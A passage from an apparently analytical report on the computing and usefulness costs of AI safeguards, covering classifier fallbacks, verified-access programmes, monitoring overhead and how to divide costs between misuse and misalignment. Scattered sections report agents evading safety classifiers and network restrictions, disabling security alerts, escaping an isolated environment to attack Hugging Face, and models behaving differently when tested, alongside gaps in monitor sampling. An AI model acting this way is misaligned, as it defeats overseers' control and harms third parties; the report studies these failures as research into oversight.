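The average can also understate the value of what people lose. In the formula for lost usefulness, the value lost per block must be averaged over the blocked requests, which may be worth much more than typical ones. Suppose a safeguard blocks four in every 1,000 harmless requests. If a typical answer is worth 50 cents, the loss seems to be $2. But if each blocked answer would have saved a researcher $50 of work, the loss is $200.

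A falling fallback rate can also be misleading. A virologist who gets Opus 4.8 every time may stop using Fable 5, and the loss of those sessions lowers the average even if the classifier hasn't improved. Developers could check for this by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored traffic.

### How Anthropic narrowed the safeguards

Anthropic relaxed the restrictions in several steps, beginning with a different model, Opus 5, which it released on 24 July with a narrower cybersecurity classifier than Fable 5's. The classifier lets Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code because defenders need to do this constantly. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* estimates from the company's tests that the new classifiers would intervene around 85%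 less often than Fable 5's.

The looser rules do not seem to have weakened protection much. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of harmful cybersecurity requests as Fable 5's did, while blocking far less defensive coding. Some of the original false alarms were therefore avoidable. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and used a language model to identify which of the sampled sessions were purely defensive.

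Anthropic ran FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult technical tasks, on Opus 5 and Fable 5. It ran each task five times on Opus 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls to the model, in 26% of trials, while Opus 5's flagged 5% of calls, in 4% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered a safety classifier on the same tasks, though this does not measure how well its safeguards would stop an attacker.

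The 26% of Fable 5's trials that had flags contained at least 42% of the calls, so they must have had at least twice as many calls on average as the other trials. Long tasks give a classifier more opportunities to trigger, as the session formula predicts, and one suspicious passage may also have caused repeated flags.

The tasks include computational biology, so the drop from 42% to 5% between the models probably has two causes. Opus 5 had a narrower cybersecurity classifier, and it lacked an equivalent of Fable 5's broad block on biology because Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable of dangerous long-running research. The drop therefore does not show that Anthropic's classifiers had become eight times better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

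Fallbacks probably also lowered Fable 5's score. It scored 33.7%, compared with 44.4% for Opus 5 and 18.7% for Opus 4.8 on its own. If the flagged trials averaged only 18.7%, Fable 5's other trials must have averaged about 39%, and fallbacks would explain about half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, since the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard, and Fable 5 may have completed parts of them itself.

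Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier on 7 August, and it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The figure for Opus 5 is similar, but this one compares the same model before and after an update. Anthropic could reduce false positives by moving the threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training the classifier to separate the two groups better, which could avoid that. According to Anthropic, the update made the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, which also allowed the company to shrink the safety margin. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no catch rates from before and after the update.

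The update most helped people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam, and it gave clinicians more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. An 85% reduction overall could therefore mean almost no change for a toxicologist.

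Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, partly as a response to customers' feedback about safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, as Opus 5 does, and Anthropic found that it blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had. It still blocked more than Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking ability. Its biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

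Restrictions can also spread to other models as they become more capable. Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has a biology classifier similar to Fable 5's and sends dual-use requests to Opus 5. A virologist who upgraded to Opus 5.5 would encounter these new fallbacks.

### Refusal, fallback and verified access

A user whose request is refused gets no answer, and the refusal can also disrupt other work. In the seconds0 test, Claude Code returned blocks as errors, and the author warns that one such error can stop a larger job shared by several agents. Software that uses Anthropic's models through the API gets a refusal when a request is blocked, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

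Users may even pay for a request that produces nothing. The current version of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says that the company charges for requests that its biology, distillation and language-model-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic chose these three classifiers because they had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks that come before any output.

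Distillation blocks on these models have no fallback, and asking Claude to repeat its reasoning word for word is one example of a blocked request. A curious user who did this after a prompt of 19,323 tokens, the Claude.ai average mentioned earlier, would pay about ten cents at Opus 5's price and get no answer. An attacker who made thousands of attempts would pay hundreds of dollars. The charge therefore burdens attackers much more, but it adds slightly to the cost of every false positive in those categories.

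A fallback harms the user only to the extent that Opus 4.8 performs worse than Fable 5. That difference was evidently small on GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5 kept second place even though Opus 4.8 answered more than a third of the questions. The difference is larger on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks that involved Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap. The published combined rate of 22.0% also fits a fallback share of about 15% better than the reported 35%, which suggests that the figures come from different subsets.

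For a specialist, a fallback can remove the reason for choosing the stronger model. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered so consistently in tests of hacking ability that the model performed nearly the same as Opus 4.8. A penetration tester who pays for Fable 5.1 therefore gets roughly the older model's performance, although the fallback answers cost less. Users who don't want a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses instead, and they can edit the request or choose another model.

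Neither option solves the problem that a legitimate request and a harmful one can be identical. An authorised penetration test and a criminal intrusion may involve the same commands, and Anthropic notes that they differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. A better classifier cannot recover that information from the text, so the developer has to get it another way, such as by checking who the customer is.

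Anthropic deals with false alarms mainly through verified access, which lets approved customers use the models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels as of October 2026. An organisation applies once, proves its identity, describes its security work and confirms that it meets the security requirements for its level. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, and customers who use Mythos 5.1 through an outside cloud provider wait about five more. A separate programme covers organisations in the life sciences.

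Verified access replaces many small losses from false alarms with a large initial cost. Suppose that applying and meeting the security requirements takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $4,000. If each avoided block saves $50, the organisation recovers the cost after 80 avoided blocks. A security company might reach that number within weeks, while a researcher who encounters two blocks a month would need more than three years.

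Some burdens continue after approval. The cybersecurity programme requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. Customers at the first level must adopt stronger login protection by 15 December 2026 and stop using API keys, the passwords that let software use the model. These rules protect against account theft, because an account with fewer restrictions would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later. It also has to pay people to review applications.

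The programme excludes some legitimate users. Individuals can apply only for the first level and need a paid plan. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest level. A company that wants to use its access for clients' security work needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers operate themselves.

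Anthropic says it is also working to use "trust signals" from users' accounts, which could help people who have no organisation to apply through. The toxicology student is probably one of them. A university might qualify for the life-sciences programme if it does research in the field, but a student reading a handout at home would most likely have to accept the weaker model's answer.

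## Will these costs stay low enough for developers to keep paying?

Developers pay for the computing that safeguards use, and they can stop whenever they choose. Whether that computing stays affordable depends partly on how fast the checking models have to grow.

### How overhead changes as models grow

Because computing per token is roughly proportional to a model's parameters, the overhead of checking all traffic is about

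overhead = k × S / P

Here S is the number of parameters in the checker, P is the number in the protected model, and k is the number of tokens the checker processes for each token the protected model processes. Suppose k is 1. A checker with 8 billion parameters adds 8% to the computation of a model with 100 billion. If the next model has 400 billion parameters and the same checker still works, the overhead falls to 2%. If the checker has to grow fourfold too, the overhead stays at 8%, and if it only has to double, the overhead is 4%.

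By the same arithmetic, the relative cost of a checker rises when developers make their models smaller. The 8-billion-parameter checker would add 40% to the cost of running a 20-billion-parameter model, even if better training had made that model as capable as the larger one.

Probes take up a smaller share of the computing as models grow. Doubling the number of activations per layer doubles the size of a simple probe but roughly quadruples the layer's parameters, so the probe's share halves.

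How small a text classifier can stay depends on what attackers can hide from it. A capable model may be able to follow a code that a much smaller classifier cannot read. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues counted attempts to teach the model a new cipher among the forbidden requests in their training data. A small classifier might recognise such an attempt even if it could not decode the messages that followed.

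Monitors for agents probably have to keep pace more closely with the models they monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor that was good enough for Sol may miss more of what Astra does. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards can grow with the models' capability. In that case S would rise with P, and monitoring would take roughly the same percentage of each new generation's computing.

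### Cheaper checks, but more of them

Developers can also improve a small checker by training it on a larger classifier's judgements. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a classifier fine-tuned from a Claude Sonnet model, which gave probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. The developer pays to run the large classifier once, during training, and the probe then applies some of what it learned to every request.

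*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds a cascade into the probe itself. The probe adds up a series of terms, starting with a linear one and followed by terms that multiply activations. It computes the more complicated terms only when the simpler ones leave the answer uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, this often matched the accuracy of the complete probe while using only slightly more parameters than a linear one. The direct saving in computing is tiny because probes already use so little. A better probe saves much more if it escalates fewer harmless cases to the next stage.

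Wider coverage raises the cost of safeguards. Suppose a second-stage classifier costs 20% as much as the protected model on each exchange it reads. If the system looks only for weapons and escalates 5% of traffic, the overhead is 1%. If checks for cybersecurity, general biology and copying of the model escalate another 15%, the overhead rises to 4%. To bring it back to 1% with the same classifier, the protected model would have to be four times as large.

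A wider safety margin like Fable 5's has a less predictable effect on cost. Widening it at the first stage sends more traffic to the expensive classifier, while widening it only at the final decision mainly blocks more answers, which saves computing.

Longer agent tasks raise k, because a monitor may read the same history several times. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers of review. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a reviewing model checks the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would mean at least 16 reviews of an eight-hour task.

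OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Before July 2026, it mainly monitored internal deployments and training runs of its most advanced models. By November, it was monitoring such models in most internal and external deployment settings.

### Why the published figures show no single trend

Two figures from Anthropic illustrate the difficulty. In early 2026 the company estimated that its new classifier system requires about 1% more computing. Around the same time, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that classifiers for biological weapons account for close to 5% of total inference costs in some models.

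Both figures could be correct. The 1% is an estimate for a new system on the traffic of one large model, while the 5% is for models already in service, some of which may have been smaller or still using older classifiers. The two percentages also have different bases, since a 5% share of the total is a 5.3% addition to everything else.

| Published figure | What it is measured against | What the safeguard does |
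|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (Sharma and colleagues) | Added to the unguarded model's cost, estimated from prices | Blocks help with chemical weapons |
| About 1% (Anthropic) | Added to the computing for Opus 4.0 traffic | Blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Close to 5% (Amodei) | Share of total inference costs in some models | Blocks help with biological weapons |
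| Up to 16% (OpenAI) | Share of total computing in some launches | Checks content against policies in several areas of risk |
| About 20% (OpenAI) | Added to the monitored inference alone | Looks for unauthorised behaviour by agents |
| About a fiftieth (Kramár and colleagues) | Cost of using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | Detects requests for help with cyberattacks |

The figures fall and then rise over time, mostly because the later ones describe different work. Only the fall from 23.7% to about 1% compares two generations of one system, and the second generation covers more kinds of weapon and guards a different model. The percentages also don't measure how much protection a safeguard provides. A developer could reduce the computing in any row by escalating fewer cases, which would lower the percentage but weaken the safeguard.

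Outsiders could compare two developers' safeguards if each published:

- the computing used by the safeguards and by the protected model, in the same unit and over the same traffic and dates;
- the model's name and the average lengths of its prompts and answers;
- the kinds of harm covered, the share of traffic checked, and the share escalated at each stage;
- the catch rate on a fixed set of attacks, and how much effort red-teamers put into defeating the system;
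- the false-positive rate for each subject.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours (one AI processor running for one hour) and label each entry by workload type, with monitoring as one of the types. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show how much computing goes to separate classifiers and monitors. It would not count separately the tokens a model spends reasoning about safety, because those are part of ordinary inference.

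Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would matter little for a 20% overhead but could hide a 1% overhead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, already covers how the company allocates its computing and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

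### How much developers will bear

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can switch easily, so a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers over time. He noted that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two image generators with fewer restrictions than DALL·E 2, became more widely used, but cautioned that they also differed in other ways.

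Developers have since paid more than 10%, but mostly where customers cannot compare prices. OpenAI's 20% is for its own research, which it does not bill to customers. The 16% for safety reasoning involved products, but only at some launches. Anthropic's 5% is below Leike's threshold, but Amodei writes that it still cuts into the company's margins. Monitoring customers' work with Astra would be a better test, but OpenAI gives no percentage for it.

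A 10% rise in computing may also raise prices by less than 10%. *“AI安全”的市场意义* ("The market significance of 'AI safety'"; Zhao Ying, 2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the bank Barclays that some AI companies have gross margins above 80% on inference. A company with an 80% margin spends $20 to deliver work that it sells for $100. A 20% overhead raises its cost to $24, so it could keep the same profit in dollars by charging 4% more. If a company spends $90 to deliver $100 of work, the same overhead raises its cost to $108, and it loses money on every sale at the old price. Leike's warning therefore becomes more serious as competition pushes prices closer to costs.

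Barclays expects margins to fall gradually to about 65% as safety costs spread. Monitoring alone would not explain that fall, because a 20% overhead would only reduce an 80% margin to 76%. The bank also estimates that monitoring will add $44 billion, or 18%, to the industry's $246 billion in computing costs in 2027, based on a 20% overhead on the $219 billion that goes to inference and later-stage training. That overhead is probably too high for inference, because it applies a percentage from OpenAI's research to every ordinary chat. Barclays also keeps the overhead the same in 2028, without allowing for the kind of engineering that made Anthropic's classifiers so much cheaper.

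Computing used for monitors is also unavailable for research or customers. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. Restrictions on research can be more disruptive than the monitoring itself. On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into higher-security environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, while the computing allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

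Developers will accept large costs, at least for a while after a serious incident, but it is less clear that they will do so for years. The Next Web reports that OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so the company is paying for monitoring while it still loses money. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said that whether it lasts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

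Competition has had a more visible effect on lost usefulness. Customers notice a blocked answer immediately, but they never see how much computing a classifier used. Complaints about blocked work from Anthropic's customers, who had other models to choose from, helped shape Fable 5.1.

### The exception for alignment research

Leike made an exception for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research to align later systems. These systems do not compete for customers, and he thought that a cost 10 or even 100 times higher could be acceptable. If the research would normally take 1% as much computing as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

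The higher end of Leike's range is harder to justify with the same example. At 100 times the cost, the research would use as much computing as the rest of the project and double the total. To stay near 10% of the development cost, the research would have to start at about 0.1%. Leike also warned that the tax could compound if it rose sharply with each generation of models.

He considered a different case in which a single research effort finds a method that works for all later models. The percentage would then matter very little, as long as people could raise the total amount in time. Delay would matter in both cases, because alignment research that falls behind would force developers to slow down or take more risk. Running 100 copies of a system in parallel adds little delay, but having a person approve every step could add months.

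### Spending heavily on a few actions

In June 2026, Ozzie Gooen argued in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* that people who raise the market objection usually assume a tax on every action. If just the 0.1% of actions that could be catastrophic cost 100 times as much, the total cost rises by only about 10%.

The result depends on selecting very few actions. A more complete formula is

overhead = s + q × (m − 1)

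Here s is the cost of examining all actions to select the critical ones, q is the share selected, and m is how many times as much a selected action costs as an unselected one. With m at 100 and q at 0.1%, the second term, q(m − 1), is 9.9%. If the company selects 1% of actions instead, the term is 99%, and the bill nearly doubles.

A selector can easily pick out 1% of ordinary actions by mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 actions are critical, and that a selector catches 95 of them but also wrongly picks out 1% of the rest. It then selects 95 critical actions and 999 ordinary ones, or about 1.1% of the total. If special treatment makes an action cost 100 times as much, the overhead is 108% before counting the cost of the selector. The five critical actions it missed get no special treatment. To bring the overhead below 20%, the selector could wrongly pick out no more than about one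 ordinary action in 1,000.

An accurate enough probe could keep s close to zero, but OpenAI does not yet rely on probes alone. Its system sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag to the next layer, because OpenAI is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Some of the traffic that OpenAI watches most closely, from the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal coding, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

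Random sampling can catch some harmful episodes that the probes miss, but it is a poor substitute for finding the right cases. At a 5% rate, each missed episode has a one-in-20 chance of review. If there are 20 such episodes and the sampling is independent, the chance of reviewing at least one is 64%. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled part of its internal traffic at only 0.2%, or one record in 500, and that this part included the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

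OpenAI also misjudged where the danger was. The Hugging Face attack began in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover. Both companies saved computing power by deciding in advance which traffic needed less attention, and at each company some of the worst behaviour occurred in that traffic.

Gooen's other suggestion is to organise work so that only a few agents can do anything critical, as a company gives only a few employees direct access to its bank account. Choosing which actions need expensive checks then costs almost nothing, because the choice can be based on each agent's permissions. But this works only if agents cannot get permissions they were not given, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of an isolated environment. OpenAI now thinks that developers should train their most advanced models with no live internet access, and it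 uses teams of its strongest models to try to break through the barriers. If those barriers hold, OpenAI needs the most expensive checks in fewer places.

### Common rules and open-weight models

Amodei worries that classifiers could create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company can lower its costs by removing them, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone kept them. Not every company uses them, and he notes that nothing requires the companies that do to keep them. The problem may be worse than a prisoner's dilemma because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people outside the industry, so the companies might not gain enough from an agreement to keep the classifiers to want one.

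He thinks voluntary standards and outside evaluations may help, but that government action may ultimately be necessary. He would start with transparency requirements, although he believes it may soon be time for a targeted law on biological weapons.

A rule that applied to all developers would prevent a company from undercutting its rivals by dropping its safeguards. It would work better if it required a level of protection rather than a level of spending. If a law had fixed classifier use at 20% of computing in 2025, Anthropic would have had no reason to find a system that adds 1%. A rule about protection would still burden developers of smaller models more, since the same classifier adds a larger percentage to a smaller model's computing.

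Rules for providers have less effect on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Users can leave out all external classifiers and monitors, and can often remove trained refusals with further fine-tuning. An attacker with a sufficiently capable open-weight model therefore does not need to get past a provider's safeguards. Legitimate users tired of false alarms may also switch to open-weight models.

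The abilities of widely available models also affect what is worth blocking. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, but considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix the ones they can. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell that year would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

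As open-weight models improve, developers may be able to relax some cybersecurity checks and block fewer defenders. The case for relaxing checks is much weaker for biological weapons, because there is no equivalent of a quick software fix, and a second source of help could still make an attack more likely.

Barclays expects open-weight models to put only limited pressure on the leading companies, partly because restrictions on distillation could widen the companies' lead over these models. If so, a leading company has a commercial reason to keep paying for classifiers that block distillation, because they also protect its lead.

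## Which of these costs are paid for alignment, and which to prevent misuse?

One way to sort safeguards is to ask whether the developer would still need each one if the model were perfectly aligned. The developer would still need a classifier that blocks distillation, because the threat comes from people who want to copy the model. A monitor that watches an agent for sabotage would have nothing to catch. Developers pay for safeguards like this monitor because the model is misaligned, or because nobody can rule that out. The answer depends on what "aligned" means, and people use the word in at least two ways.

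### Two readings of alignment

Paul Christiano gave the narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). An AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. He later called this property intent alignment, for example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

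If an aligned model is one that only tries to do what its user wants, a weapons classifier would still be needed, because the model would help a poisoner as willingly as a toxicology student. The classifier's cost is therefore a cost of preventing misuse. So is the cost of training the model to refuse, which makes it less aligned with the users it turns away.

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 uses a broader reading of alignment, which counts "cooperation with misuse of the model by a user" as misaligned behaviour. A perfectly aligned model in this sense would refuse every harmful request, however cleverly worded, so the weapons classifier would have nothing to stop. On this reading, the jailbreaks that Astra failed to refuse in OpenAI's tests are alignment failures, and a classifier that catches them compensates for those failures.

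The two readings differ partly over whom the model serves. If H is the developer, a well-motivated model will try to refuse the poisoner, because that is what the developer wants, but it may fail. An attacker could exploit the model's ignorance by passing off chemical reagents as food flavourings. The model would still be aligned under Christiano's definition, like the assistant who bought apples, but the developer would need the classifier to guard against such mistakes. The classifier is redundant only if alignment is defined to require reliable results as well as good motives. Christiano considered broader definitions defensible but preferred his own, because the broader ones include problems that he thought were less urgent and would probably need different techniques.

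Some safeguards would be needed even if a model refused every harmful request. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone could train a second model on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security, and how that model might then learn skills that also work for attacks. The original model would answer every request, because each one is harmless. Detecting the campaign requires comparing requests across many conversations, but the model has access to only one at a time. Verified access would also still be needed, since the model may be unable to tell an authorised penetration test from a criminal intrusion.

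Other distillation attacks do depend on a fault in the model, because they try to make it reveal its hidden chain of thought, which is especially valuable as training data. In an internal OpenAI test, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If training alone could stop a model from ever revealing its reasoning, the developer could drop the external checks against this attack and keep only those that look for patterns across requests.

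The test may misclassify the tokens that a model spends reasoning about safety. On the broader reading, this cost would remain even with perfect alignment, because the model would still have to work out whether a question about nerve agents was safe to answer. Yet there is a good case for counting it as a cost of alignment, since the reasoning is part of how the model reaches the right decision. So a safeguard that passes the test is not necessarily there to prevent misuse.

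### One model with different safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5 with every classifier running, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers gets Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same.

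The running costs differ most clearly in lost usefulness. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks, while the company describes Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Early users found that Fable 5 also blocks harmless work. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but a defender who uses it avoids the cybersecurity blocks.

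The amount of computing probably differs too, but by how much is unknown. Anthropic launched both models at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the prices don't show the difference. A lifted classifier might also keep running in the background to record what it would have blocked, and then lifting it would save no computing. If the cybersecurity and biology classifiers each added 1% to the computing, and lifting one meant switching it off, the overhead would be 2% for the public and 1% for each group of specialists.

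A model's alignment therefore does not determine its safeguard overhead. The overhead differs between these versions because Anthropic vets the customers who get Mythos 5.

The comparison does not rule out that some safeguards compensate for misalignment. Anthropic lifted checks on what people ask for, and only for people it had reason to trust. It kept the 30-day data retention for both models, and it monitors what its models do when its own staff use them. Measuring the savings from better alignment would require varying the model's alignment while keeping the users the same, but this comparison varies the users instead.

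The comparison also cannot show which reading of alignment is right, because both predict the same policy. On the narrow reading, Anthropic has removed a protection against criminals from a service that criminals cannot easily join. On the broader reading, the model is as likely as before to help an attacker who asks, but few attackers have access to it.

The Claude Opus 5 system card reports that the model was Anthropic's most aligned so far on an automated audit, and that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. If the cybersecurity classifiers existed mainly to make up for poor alignment, Opus 5 should have needed fewer of them than Fable 5. It kept the same cybersecurity coverage, except for source-code searches, which Anthropic allowed to help defenders.

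Someone who favours the broader reading could reply that a small improvement in alignment is not enough to make a classifier unnecessary. Without a classifier, the expected harm from one harmful request is

expected harm = c × h

Here c is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, and h is the average harm if it does. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and the average harm is $1 million, the expected harm is $1,000 per harmful request. A better-aligned model that complies half as often reduces this to $500, which could still justify a classifier that costs a fraction of a cent per request. A more capable model can also need more protection even if its c is the same, because its h can be higher.

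### Monitors and the cost of not knowing

If a developer knew that its agents would never do anything unauthorised on their own initiative, it would not need monitors that exist only to catch such behaviour.

Under Christiano's definition, such monitors would still be useful even then, because an aligned agent can misunderstand an instruction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. The agent may well have been trying to do what the user wanted, but someone still needed to notice that the alerts were off.

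Anthropic found similar cases when it monitored Opus 5 inside the company. The model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. Some of these cases could count as aligned if alignment means trying to do what the user wants, but they look much more like misalignment if it means trying to do what Anthropic wants, since Anthropic set the restrictions.

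A developer also cannot directly check whether a model is aligned. OpenAI says it cannot put a model in every situation the model might encounter, so it relies on fixed tests, observation of real work, and AI auditors that search for ways to make the model misbehave. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI expected models that reason a lot about what an evaluator wants to behave better in tests than in real use, but it found that they respected warnings more often in real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better outside them.

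Some failures appear only when people start using the model. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access to it. The company used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, and it added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Part of what a developer spends on observing a model in use therefore pays for better alignment later.

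A rough calculation shows how much observation a developer needs. If an agent misbehaves on each task with an independent probability p, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p has to observe enough clean tasks for that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about

n = 3 / p

To show that fewer than one task in a million goes wrong, the developer needs about 3 million tasks in a row without a failure. If the monitor detects only half of all failures, the developer needs about 6 million. The tasks also have to resemble the ones the agent will do later, and the developer can't guarantee that with a formula.

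Even so, measurement need not be expensive for a large service. If agents complete a billion tasks a year, a sample of 3 million is 0.3% of them. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 20%, monitoring that sample would add only 0.06% to the year's computing, while monitoring every task would add 20%. Nearly all the extra spending is for the chance to stop a failure as it happens, which a sample cannot provide.

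Companies pay both amounts because they don't know whether their model is aligned. Suppose two companies each monitor all their agents' work at an overhead of 20%. One company's model is perfectly aligned, while the other's would commit sabotage once in every million tasks. The two companies would pay the same, apart from a few extra investigations at the second. The first company is paying entirely for verification and for insurance that it turns out not to need, but it can't know that in advance.

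Verification is therefore a separate cost from making a model aligned and from preventing misuse. LessWrong defines the alignment tax as the cost of "ensuring" alignment. A company that has an aligned model but cannot tell that it is aligned has arguably not ensured alignment, so the tax would include verification. A definition that compares an aligned system with an unaligned one, and assumes everyone knows which is which, would leave verification out.

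Safeguards can make verification harder. OpenAI points out that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them. If a monitor halts an agent after one suspicious step, nobody finds out whether the next step would have been harmful. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. For tasks that use tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. The simulation and the AI auditors use computing, but the amount depends on how many models OpenAI tests and how thoroughly, not on customer traffic. By the earlier distinction these are one-off costs, although each new generation of models may need fresh evidence.

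### Dividing a shared cost

Many checks guard against both misuse and misalignment. An agent that copies a customer database leaves much the same record whether a user asked it to steal the data or it decided to by itself. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, is harder to classify because the attacker is misusing the agent and the agent is also acting against its user's wishes. A single monitor can flag all three cases, and an investigator may not know which one occurred until the costly work is done.

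The better way to split the cost between misuse and alignment is to estimate what each check would cost by itself. Splitting it in proportion to the number of alerts of each kind would be misleading, because most of the computing goes into reading records that contain no problem. Suppose a check for misuse alone would cost 6 units and a check for misalignment alone would cost 10. A combined system would cost 12 rather than 16, because it reads each record only once.

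If the model were known to be perfectly aligned, the developer could replace the combined system with the misuse check and save 12 − 6 = 6 units. If misuse disappeared instead, the developer would save 12 − 10 = 2 units. These savings add up to 8 units, so the remaining 4 serve both purposes. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing joint costs, would split those 4 units equally, assigning 8 units in total to misalignment and 4 to misuse.

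Misalignment's share of the 12 units is therefore 50% if it includes only what perfect alignment would save, about 67% under the Shapley rule, and 83% if it includes the full stand-alone cost of the misalignment check. None of these answers is wrong, but the first best fits the test of the perfectly aligned model, because that test is about which spending would stop. OpenAI and Anthropic do not divide their published figures this way.

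Sometimes a safeguard's setting makes it almost unnecessary to divide its cost between alignment and preventing misuse. The 20% that OpenAI reports for monitoring comes from training and evaluation, where there are no customers to misuse the model. An employee could misuse it, but nearly all of the cost must be for detecting misalignment or ruling it out. Anthropic's figure of about 1% is for a system that screens conversations for help with weapons. On the narrow reading, that whole cost is for preventing misuse.

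### Where developers draw the line

OpenAI describes alignment as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". It lists three safeguards that reinforce each other. Alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, monitoring detects the ones that still happen, and security limits what a system can reach. The company's account of Astra also describes monitoring as a second line of defence behind alignment.

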